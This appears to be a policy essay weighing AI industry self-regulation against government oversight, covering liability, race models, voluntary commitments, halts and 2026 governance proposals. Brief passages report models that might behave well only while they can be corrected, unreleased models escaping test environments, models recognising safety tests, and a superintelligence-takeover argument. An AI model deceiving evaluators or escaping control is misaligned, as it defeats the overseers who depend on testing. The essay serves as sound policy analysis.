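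The expertise argument should weaken with time, because governments can acquire expertise. The AI100 panel recommended building up technical knowledge in government, and the National Science and Technology Council wanted agencies to recruit senior technical staff and borrow experts from universities. The job is also fairly small, since the Institute for Security and Technology counts only roughly five frontier developers. It suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. Lack of access is even easier to fix, because a law can require firms to let testers in. The expertise argument supports self-regulation only until regulators catch up, which may never happen without funding.

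### Speed

A company can change a safety rule in days, while a legislature usually needs months or years. According to AI100, Google, Facebook and Amazon lobbied before 2016 to stop the government from classifying them as critical infrastructure, because they feared that the resulting regulation would slow their rapid product cycles. In 2026 the Cato Institute argued that a private body could update safety tests at close to the pace of model development.

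Anthropic's handling of a model called Mythos is probably the best example in the argument's favour. In April 2026 the company announced that it had trained Mythos but considered it too dangerous for general release. Anthropic said the model could disable software that power plants, banks and armed forces use every day, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026). The company could hold Mythos back without waiting for a new law.

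The government's own attempts to act quickly have been clumsier. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, criticised a weeks-long shutdown based on what he called questionable export controls. He thought the White House's approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

But a firm that can tighten its own rules in days can loosen them just as fast. Anthropic was free to reverse its decision to hold Mythos back. ARI says that developers have backslid on safety commitments over the past year and allegedly reinterpreted requirements they had set for themselves. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) proposes remedying this by backing the voluntary rules with binding enforcement or federal oversight.

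A law can also set a goal and leave the methods to the firms. AI100 described a study of privacy regulation in the United States and four European countries. In Spain and France, which had strict and detailed rules, companies concentrated on avoiding fines. Companies in the United States and Germany took more responsibility for privacy and hired professional privacy staff. Opponents of regulation can fairly cite this as evidence against detailed rules, but it does not support leaving companies alone, because the American and German systems combined broad goals with tough transparency requirements and "meaningful enforcement". The study also covered only five countries, and a privacy failure does less harm than an engineered epidemic would.

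Regulators can plan for change too. The American rule for small drones, which took effect in August 2016, limited most flights to daylight, a height of 400 feet and the operator's line of sight. The aviation agency intended to relax these limits as it gathered evidence on how to do so safely. AI tests go out of date much faster than altitude limits, which is a lasting reason to let technical experts choose and revise the tests, but not to let firms decide whether a failed test should stop a release.

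### Premature law

A law written too early may define its subject badly and then be hard to change. The AI100 panel thought that attempts to regulate AI in general would be "misguided", because AI "isn't any one thing" and its risks vary greatly between uses. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes this finding and agrees. A program that reads medical scans and a drone that inspects bridges have little in common that a single safety rule could cover.

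The National Science and Technology Council agreed with private-sector experts that AI as capable as a person across all mental tasks was at least decades away, and concluded that fears of superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It also argued that the right policies would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, with the government dealing with existing risks to security, privacy and safety while funding research on later ones. The American Action Forum's *What's Missing From the White House's Reports on AI?* (2016) welcomed the decision not to seek broad regulation "right now".

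In 2026 Londoño wrote in the Washington Examiner that the government should avoid inflexible rules, which might "smother a fast-moving technology" while people were still learning what it was good for. He also feared that officials who reacted harshly to present models would react even more harshly to stronger ones. The Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* records a more specific complaint, that nobody had explained what the White House's voluntary testing framework was supposed to achieve. It is sensible to ask what any test is for, including one that a company designs for itself.

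Critics challenged the forecast at the time. HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence* objected that the White House had simply assumed that the dangers it called long-term were far off. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the same mistake had led to weak recommendations on transparency. The council's own report cited some contrary evidence, a survey in which half of AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040 and a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

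Within ten years, Anthropic had trained a model that it considered too dangerous to release. The claim that the right policies would be the same whether or not advanced AI is dangerous therefore looks weak now. Checking whether a model can attack a power grid, and withholding it if it can, is expensive and makes little sense unless the danger is real.

Defining what to regulate has become easier, but it is still a problem. A law on frontier models doesn't have to cover medical scanners and drones, but it does have to specify which models it covers. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* objects to rules based purely on computing power instead of actual risk. A computing-power threshold could miss a smaller model with dangerous skills.

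The argument that it is too early to regulate is temporary, but it can last a long time if nobody agrees on when to stop waiting. The council discussed milestones that might show general AI was approaching, such as a robot that could do the full range of routine housework as well as a person. A government watching for that robot could easily have overlooked Mythos, which was dangerous without a physical body. The council also warned that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor. The White House accord is vaguer about timing, stating that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". The Trump administration has already moved slightly in that direction with an executive order in June that created the first federal review framework for frontier models, although participation is voluntary (Liu, 2026).

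### Reputation, customers and liability

Companies have commercial reasons to avoid selling dangerous products. Customers leave, newspapers report the failure, and victims sue. At the White House workshops in 2016, AI experts said that concern about safety and control was one of the main limits on real-world use of AI. The AI100 panel expected the public to be especially unforgiving of machines. It thought each self-driving car accident would attract more attention than one caused by a human driver, even if self-driving cars had fewer accidents.

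Trump seems to have had something like this in mind when he said that company leaders "understand that they have to self-police". OpenAI's blueprint relies more on the courts. It would keep firms liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour (protection from lawsuits). The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint states this as a single principle, so lawmakers would still have to turn it into a workable standard.

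These pressures work best when customers can see what went wrong. The National Science and Technology Council described a photo-captioning program that labelled some pictures of dark-skinned people as gorillas, although tests had shown it was accurate on a high percentage of photos. The error was offensive and easy to recognise, so the developer had a strong reason to fix it. But the public discovered it only after release, which would be too late for a model that helped someone start an epidemic.

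Firms also don't lose reputation over incidents that stay hidden. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a May 2026 incident that OpenAI did not report, involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the European Union's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be partly responsible, so these cases don't prove that OpenAI was hiding anything, but they show how little information customers may have when they judge a company. In AI100's privacy example, strict transparency rules helped journalists and campaigners hold companies to account, which suggests that reputational pressure works better when backed by law.

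Unlike the arguments that firms have the most expertise and that regulation is premature, the argument from customer pressure could justify self-regulation permanently, because customers will always dislike products that fail them. That pressure may well be enough for everyday faults, such as a chatbot that gives wrong train times. The argument is much weaker for catastrophic risk, even as a case for temporary self-regulation, because much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product.

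### Displacement to less careful developers

Strict rules in one country might push AI development to another. The AI100 panel called regulation that relocates innovation "counterproductive", though it was thinking mainly of lost benefits. The risk to safety is more serious. If a cautious American firm has to stop work on a model, a less careful developer abroad may build it instead, and the world may be in more danger than before.

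Trump put the general idea bluntly in September when he said, "We can't stifle it" (Kinnard, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg made the same argument when he warned that even a month's delay could cost the United States its lead. Similar worries exist in Europe, where Mario Draghi's review of competitiveness urged the EU to concentrate on closing its innovation gap. Within the United States, the complaint is usually about conflicting state laws. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argued that such a patchwork is costly and self-defeating, and that a federal law could help if it replaced the state rules.

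A country can reduce the problem by applying its rules to any model sold there, wherever the firm trained it. The EU's reporting duty, for example, applies to OpenAI, an American company. OpenAI could not escape the duty by moving its laboratory unless it also gave up its European customers. But this approach does little about a developer that never sells in Europe or a criminal who steals a model's weights.

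The displacement argument also counts against self-governance. If a strict law in one country helps less careful developers elsewhere, a strict rule at one firm helps its less careful competitors, which is the usual worry about race dynamics. The effect may be quicker between firms, because a business can switch to another company's model in an afternoon, while moving a laboratory, its staff and its data centres abroad would take years. Anyone who thinks displacement makes national rules futile should therefore doubt that a firm can sustain strict rules of its own.

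At most, the argument justifies leaving firms alone until the main AI countries agree on common rules. Brookings thinks such agreements are years away and that Congress should therefore act first. It places exclusive self-regulation "somewhere between naïveté and hubris" and calls for independent audits, with serious penalties for firms that break the rules. Such a law would drive more development abroad the more it cost firms. Requiring them to pass a safety test before selling a model would cost them much less than banning them from training it.

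## The case against relying on the firms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two reasons to doubt that a developer alone could safely handle a very capable AI system. The system might behave well only while people could still correct it, so passing every test would prove little. And the first developer to build such a system might gain a large enough lead to dominate the world, which would give every developer a reason to hurry. Bostrom hoped developers would collaborate, and suggested that firms promise early on to share any astronomical profits with everyone, while the promise still cost them almost nothing. He did not conclude that governments should regulate the field straight away.

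The lawyer Matthew Scherer thought that ordinary law would struggle with AI because research on it was "discreet, diffuse, discrete, and opaque" (*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2016). Developers could work without large visible sites, in many places at once, using parts that others had built separately, and outsiders might not be able to tell how the result worked. A regulator might not find the work, and a court might not be able to decide afterwards who should have foreseen the harm. Scherer proposed to regulate AI indirectly through liability. An agency would certify systems as safe, and the makers of certified systems would face only limited claims. Anyone who sold an uncertified system would have to pay for the harm it did, however careful they had been.

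This description is now partly out of date. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, and only about five developers do it, so a regulator could easily find them. But the models are as opaque as Scherer expected.

Elon Musk made the best-known appeal for early regulation in July 2017, when he told a meeting of US governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). Governments usually set up an agency only after years of accidents and public anger, which Musk thought would be too late for AI. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he said that companies have to race because a competitor with better AI would crush them and shareholders would complain if their company fell behind. Only a regulator, he argued, could tell all of them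 "you all need to really pause". Musk later founded xAI and now runs it as a competitor in that race.

Tom Wheeler's objection is about who should hold power. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, he wrote that "power does not regulate itself" and that democratic institutions should write the rules. He returned to the theme in September 2026 in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, where he considered how to make AI companies take decisions in the public interest. His objection would apply even to a very careful firm, because nobody elected it, though an elected government could also handle the risk badly. His argument is relevant to containment mainly because the people who would suffer most from a catastrophe have no say in how much risk a firm accepts, and the firm has financial reasons to accept more than they would.

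### Limited liability

Limited liability means a company's owners can lose what they invested but don't have to pay its remaining debts. The following example is invented, although the firm's value is close to Anthropic's after its first day of trading.

A firm worth $1.75 trillion can earn $50 billion by releasing a model. The release has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in harm, a little less than the world economy produces in a year.

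| | The firm | Society, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Loss if the disaster happens | At most $1.75 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance | At most $17.5 billion | $1 trillion |
| Expected result | A gain of at least $32.5 billion | A loss of $950 billion |
| Highest chance of disaster worth accepting | About 2.9% | 0.05% |

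The firm should therefore go ahead with the release if it cares only about money, even though the risks far outweigh the benefits for everyone else. It would accept about 57 times as much risk as society should.

The example leaves out the value customers get above the price they pay, and that value could be large. But even if it were $500 billion, society's expected loss would still be $450 billion.

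In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made the same point about firms' limited ability to pay, although all three worked at OpenAI. They also doubted that customers could make up for this, because few can judge how safe a complicated model is.

But companies consist of people, who don't want to cause an epidemic and could die in one. Askell and colleagues agreed. They treated the firm that cares only about profit as a worst case, and warned that assuming companies are like this could encourage them to behave that way. So the example shows only the financial incentives, which staff who want to be more careful have to resist every time they release a model.

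Changes to liability law could help with smaller disasters. Ramakrishnan argued in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should adapt a rule from product liability that applies when a product malfunctions. Under such a rule, a victim can win without proving exactly what was wrong inside the product, which would be valuable with a system as opaque as an AI model. But a firm that can pay $1.75 trillion still can't pay $100 trillion, however easily the victims win in court. Askell and colleagues expected that the largest losses would be too much for an insurer as well.

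A penalty imposed before any disaster avoids this problem. In the example, a regulator could fine the firm for releasing the model without passing a safety test. If the regulator had a 50% chance of catching the firm, the fine would have to be more than $65 billion to cancel the expected gain, and a firm would be unlikely to impose such a fine on itself.

### The race to be first

Competition can make developers take too much risk even if each fully shares society's fear of a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

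1. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers another team's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change by itself.

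Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team took every precaution, its score would be −0.2. The weaker team could then win with a safety level just under 0.7, and it would prefer a roughly 70% chance of success to letting its enemy win. The stronger team therefore has to cut its precautions. It is secure only when its safety level falls to 0.3, because its score is then 0.5, which the weaker team could at best match by abandoning safety altogether. The stronger team then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

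If enmity is only 0.5, the stronger team can keep its safety level at 0.6. The weaker team could overtake it by setting its own safety level just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because letting the stronger team win is worth 0.3 to it (0.6 × 0.5). The chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, when the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

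Averaging over all the capabilities that n teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster. When μ is small, the formulas are:

- 1 − μ/(en) if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own
- 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if each team knows only its own capability
- 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if every team knows every capability

The chance in the top formula reaches zero when μ equals en. The bottom one needs an extra term, (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), once μ is larger than e. Setting μ to 1 gives these results:

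| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, a small cut in precautions raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many competitors it has. But the team bears the extra risk only if it wins, which with five teams happens only a fifth of the time. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than the speed gained by cutting precautions. Then only weak teams cut them, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

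More enmity also increases the danger. More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that the safest situation was one in which no team knew how capable any team was, including itself. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows another team is close behind has a reason to hurry. AI developers publish test scores for most new models, so the real race is probably closer to the right-hand column, although firms can keep their unreleased models secret.

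The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single race with a definite end, and its teams can't make agreements and face no regulator. An enmity of 1 is also extreme, since few executives would see a competitor's safe success as being as bad as a catastrophe. But the basic mechanism doesn't depend on greed or on harm to outsiders, so it would affect a well-meaning firm too. A company that trusts only itself to build the technology safely might be especially willing to hurry, because it would see losing as dangerous.

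### Cooperation between firms

Askell and colleagues asked when firms could escape such a race by cooperating. They compared what a firm can expect from being careful with what it can expect from cutting corners. The firm should be careful when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the probability the firm assigns to its competitor being careful. The firm gets a if both firms are careful, b if only it is, c if only its competitor is, and d if neither is.

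Some invented payoffs show how this works. If both firms are careful, each gets 8, and if both cut corners, each gets 3. If only one cuts corners, it gets 10 and the careful one gets nothing. Cutting corners is better whatever the competitor does, so both firms end up with 3 when they could have had 8. Now suppose customers punish a firm that is less careful than its competitor, reducing its payoff from 10 to 6. Being careful becomes the better choice for any firm that is more than 60% sure its competitor will be careful too. If the firms also realize that they would both get nothing if both cut corners, being careful is the better choice even for a firm that has only a little trust in its competitor.

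Askell and colleagues identified five things that make cooperation easier: more trust, a larger gain from shared caution, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful competitor, and a larger loss when everyone is careless. Bostrom's profit-sharing promise would help with several of these, because losing the race would matter less if the winner had to share. OpenAI made a different promise in 2018: if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

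Firms also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a reason to keep their word so that others will trust them next time. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this incentive because it covers only a single race. But the incentive is weaker if AI improves in a sudden leap, because one firm might then gain such a large lead that it no longer needed anyone's trust. Askell and colleagues accepted this, and also admitted that it may be hard to tell whether a firm is keeping an agreement, since there are many degrees of caution between complete safety and none.

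The advice on whether firms should share information seems to conflict. Askell and colleagues wanted firms to be more open so that they could trust one another, while Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing one another's capabilities made a race worse. Firms could partly resolve this by disclosing their precautions but not their progress. Separating the two completely would be difficult, because a report on how a firm contains a dangerous capability also reveals that its model has one.

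Drug companies also want to be first to market, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues thought this was because regulation, lawsuits and customers had raised the lowest standard a company could get away with. Their argument counters the claim that a race to the bottom is inevitable, but it gives less support to leaving firms alone. They did think industry could create some of the necessary incentives itself.

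Competition law is another obstacle. It generally forbids competitors to agree on how much to produce, and an agreement to delay new models could look similar. Goodman, a speaker at a 2026 policy discussion, wanted antitrust exemptions for AI safety work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the large AI companies' own request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a joint delay would also protect the leading firms from one another, and officials would struggle to distinguish caution from collusion. But firms can still share a good deal, such as methods for testing whether a model helps with weapons, without agreeing on release dates.

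### Promises with penalties

A voluntary commitment might work if breaking it carried a penalty. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using a simulated race between pairs of developers. Each race lasted about 100 rounds, and the prize for winning was very large. Safe work cost more, and unsafe work was one and a half times as fast, but an unsafe winner might suffer a disaster and lose everything it had gained. Over time, developers tended to copy the strategies that had earned the most.

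The outcome without any promises depended on the chance of disaster. At this speed, if the chance was below 33%, the developers as a group did better by taking risks. If it was above 78%, they learned to work safely without any outside pressure. In between, they would all have been better off working safely, but most of them learned not to. (For unsafe work that is s times as fast, the two boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).)

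Han and colleagues then let two developers promise each other to work safely. The agreement took effect only if both joined, and the other developer or an outside institution could punish anyone who broke it by slowing them down. Developers who refused to promise went unpunished, even when they worked unsafely.

Promises greatly reduced unsafe work in the middle range, where it was the main problem. In the lower part of that range, the most successful developers made the promise, kept it and punished cheats. The scheme worked well when punishing slowed the punisher much less than the cheat, but some cheats survived when it slowed both equally. Punishment by an institution gave similar results, and it worked less well when the penalty was smaller.

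Han and colleagues saw an advantage in letting firms choose not to make a promise, because punishing all unsafe work also discouraged risks that were worth taking. That is reasonable if a disaster would ruin only the developer. But the simulation counts only the developers' own gains and losses, so a 30% chance of disaster falls in the range where taking the risk is best for them as a group. If a disaster could kill outsiders, that range would be far smaller, and it would be much harder to justify leaving firms unpunished because they had never made a promise.

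The scheme's way of restraining developers who stay out raises another difficulty. In the simulation, a developer willing to make the promise works unsafely if the other side refuses, so refusing brings no advantage in speed. In the real world, this would mean that careful firms drop their safeguards whenever they face a careless competitor.

Real commitments have usually had weaker penalties than the simulated ones. In May 2024, 16 organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to set limits on severe risks and potentially to halt development if they couldn't stay within them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* called such promises useful but insufficient, because companies could break them "without serious repercussions" and the pursuit of profit could weaken them.

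A reader of the newsletter who had studied voluntary commitments in other industries thought this was too simple. A company that abandons a promise looks untrustworthy to its staff and regulators, and it may face claims for deceptive advertising or, if it is publicly traded, for misleading investors. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle established teams and procedures. The threat of investor claims is more relevant now that Anthropic is a listed company. But investors sue over money they have lost, and a company might well earn more by releasing a model than by keeping its promise. Several developers have already weakened such commitments.

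### Firms that sign nothing

Penalties for breaking an agreement don't apply to a firm that never signed it, and one such firm can undo much of what the others achieve. In the earlier invented example, six firms each had a 2% chance of a serious lapse in a year, and the chance that all six would go five years without one was about 55%. If five of them sign an agreement and cut their yearly risk to 0.5%, while the sixth carries on as before, the group's chance rises to about 80%. But if the sixth firm uses the opportunity to get ahead and its yearly risk rises to 10%, the group's chance falls to about 52%, slightly lower than before the agreement.

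A national law can bind every firm in the country, including those that would rather not sign a voluntary agreement. Supporters of voluntary agreements can reply that a law has gaps too, especially when a developer is abroad.

### Conflicts of interest

Even a firm with no competitors would have a conflict of interest in judging its own model, because it has already paid for the training and wants to sell the result. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former members of OpenAI's board, argued in the Economist in 2024 that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. They had inside knowledge from serving on the board, but they had also been on the losing side of a bitter dispute, and both left after the board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

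Some people inside the industry have made similar arguments. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, who had a position at OpenAI, and Jack Clark, who was at Anthropic, warned that relying too much on self-regulation fails to make AI companies answer to democratic demands. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (Brookings, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, 2026).

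Such statements have two plausible explanations, and both could be true. A firm in a race may want a rule that binds everyone because it would like to be more careful but would fall behind if it acted alone. It may also want to help write that rule to suit its own business, which is known as regulatory capture. Noah (2026) raised this concern in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, arguing that the country needed regulation but should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Brookings commentary similarly warned that the companies would prefer standards limited to technical matters, because these would look like accountability without changing how the companies behave. The commentary disclosed that Google and Meta are donors to Brookings.

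Outside checks reduce the conflict of interest only if the checkers are independent. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that auditors need data and computing power which the companies mostly control, and that enforcement is weak if all the capable experts work for the firms. For example, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, wrote a 91-page report on a 2026 incident without being paid or seeing all the relevant files. They relied on $400,000 in credits that OpenAI gave them to use its models. That doesn't mean they were biased, and unpaid researchers may be freer to criticise than paid ones. But OpenAI could have made the investigation much harder by refusing to help.

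### Halting development

The most radical critics think that neither the firms nor a regulator could make the most advanced AI safe, and that governments should stop its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task) with methods like today's, it will kill everyone.

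Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it directly, and nobody can reliably read the resulting goals from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence made this way to want things its makers never intended. It would have no particular reason to keep people alive, and would take the resources it needed for its own purposes. They also think humanity would get only one attempt, because safety methods that worked on weaker systems would get their first real test on a system capable of defeating them.

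In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no team can currently choose a safety level anywhere near 1. On their view, a careful or strictly supervised firm would therefore fail almost as surely as a careless one. They want an international treaty that bans work towards superintelligence everywhere and requires monitoring of the most advanced AI chips. Countries would have to enforce it even against those that hadn't signed, by destroying a data centre if necessary.

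In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. The major laboratories did not pause training.

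By 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had also called for a slower pace, after several incidents in which unreleased models escaped from their test environments, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Dario Amodei has urged a coordinated pause. These proposals fall far short of the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want. A pause gives researchers time to improve their safety methods, which is worthwhile only if those methods can eventually succeed.

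The case for a permanent or indefinite halt depends on how hard alignment is. The evidence that models can recognise safety tests supports the worry that a system might pass them and still be dangerous, but it doesn't show that alignment is unsolvable or that the first failure would be fatal. Supporters of a halt answer that developers should have to prove a system safe before building it, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. This argument is strong if there is even a moderate chance that they are right about the danger, although a halt would delay medical and scientific advances that could save many lives.

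People also disagree about whether a halt is possible. Tiedrich, another speaker in the discussion that Broadband Breakfast covered, said, "Pauses don't work". Goodman was less sure, and suggested pausing to give governance time to catch up. The main practical hope for enforcing a halt is to track specialised chips, which frontier training needs in large numbers. The Center for AI Safety has proposed placing legal duties on the companies that design, make and rent out those chips, so that governments can see who is training what. The United States and China could use similar checks to enforce a treaty, but they would have to lower the permitted number of chips whenever researchers found a way to train the same model with fewer.

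## The case for self-regulation under government supervision

The best-known theory behind supervised self-regulation comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the sociologist John Braithwaite. Braithwaite had earlier studied the inspection of coal mines and nursing homes.

Regulators had long argued about whether to punish companies or persuade them. Ayres and Braithwaite thought regulators should try persuasion first and punish when it fails. Some managers obey the law because they think it is right, and others only when it pays. Treating them all as criminals will annoy the honest ones, who may start hiding problems, but persuasion alone gives the dishonest ones no reason to change.

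### The pyramid of sanctions

Ayres and Braithwaite arranged a regulator's sanctions in a pyramid. The regulator starts at the bottom by talking to the company. If that fails, the next steps are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and loss of the licence, which puts it out of business. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there. The regulator moves up a step when a company refuses to cooperate and moves back down once the company reforms.

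The threat of severe sanctions is supposed to make persuasion work, because managers take advice more seriously when ignoring it could eventually close the company. But managers have to believe the threat, so regulators also need milder sanctions, which can deter better if officials are willing to use them. In a hypothetical case, a developer can save $2 billion by skipping a safety test, and the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing. If the only sanction is a permanent ban that would cost the developer $200 billion, officials might use it over one skipped test only 1% of the time. The expected cost is then 0.5 × 0.01 × $200 billion, or $1 billion, so the developer still gains by skipping the test. If officials can instead suspend sales of that one model, at a cost of $6 billion, and would do so 80% of the time, the expected cost rises to $2.4 billion, which is more than the developer would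 save.

A government can apply the same idea to a whole industry by letting it regulate itself and threatening stricter regulation if that fails. Under the next stricter option, which Ayres and Braithwaite called enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own rules, an agency approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. The company's compliance staff make the daily inspections and must tell the agency if managers overrule them. Frontier developers already write their own safety frameworks, which is perhaps half of this arrangement. At the federal level, the United States mostly lacks the other half, an agency that can reject a weak framework or punish a company for ignoring it.

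The American government gave a crude demonstration of this theory in the summer of 2026. Its June executive order set up a voluntary review of new models, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the threat of immediate export controls behind it. An export-control order froze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models overnight. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid a similar freeze, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. The threat clearly produced cooperation. But the government had almost no options between a polite request and a freeze, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating an end to its freeze without established rules.

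AI also puts some strain on the theory, because moving up the pyramid takes time and works only if a company can misbehave more than once before anything terrible happens. That is usually true of a badly run nursing home, but an AI developer could cause a catastrophe with its first serious breach. A supervisor would therefore have to react firmly to early signs of trouble, such as a late report or a skipped test.

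### The 2026 proposals

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation funded by the American brokerage firms it oversees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would voluntarily share those models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, attempts to get round safeguards, and signs of deception.

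Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before being released in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent experts to hold a majority on the board.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published a month earlier, proposes a less strict plan. The board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, but the paper does not mention an independent majority. Auditors would check once a year whether a company had followed its own framework. The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditors finalised their report, which would go to the body confidentially.

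In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei argues for an aviation-style agency that could block or reverse a model's release. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would see the models and the full risk report, then publish its own opinion.

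The agency that Anthropic proposes might have less power than the comparison with aviation suggests. Under one safeguard that the company offers lawmakers, the agency could act only if the developer had not done the required work, if the evaluator was unsuitable or had too little time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own judgement of a risk. Under another safeguard, it would have to go to court. These limits would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but they would make the choice of evaluator extremely important. Anthropic recognises that developers may shop around for a lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

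OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework based on state safety laws, with CAISI, the existing federal body that tests AI models, as the main federal institution. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* asks Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and monitor progress towards AI that improves itself. CAISI would also help set standards and certify outside evaluators, according to OpenAI's *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*.

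| Proposal | Who writes the tests | Who could stop a release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The standards body, at first in consultation with developers | Nobody at first; later, a model that failed could not enter the US market | Mostly the industry |
| Google | The industry body, with federal experts | No explicit power; developers attest that they followed their frameworks | The industry |
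| Amodei and Anthropic | Developers for their own tests; evaluators, who may be private or public, for the outside check | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Developers for their own tests; the government or a pooled fund for evaluators |
| OpenAI | CAISI, with certified evaluators | Not specified | The government for CAISI; developers for their annual auditors |

Other large developers disagree about whether anyone should review a model before its release. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Meta rejects the idea and would instead give the government technical staff and partly trained models during training. Microsoft, by contrast, proposed licences in 2023 for powerful models and the data centres that train them.

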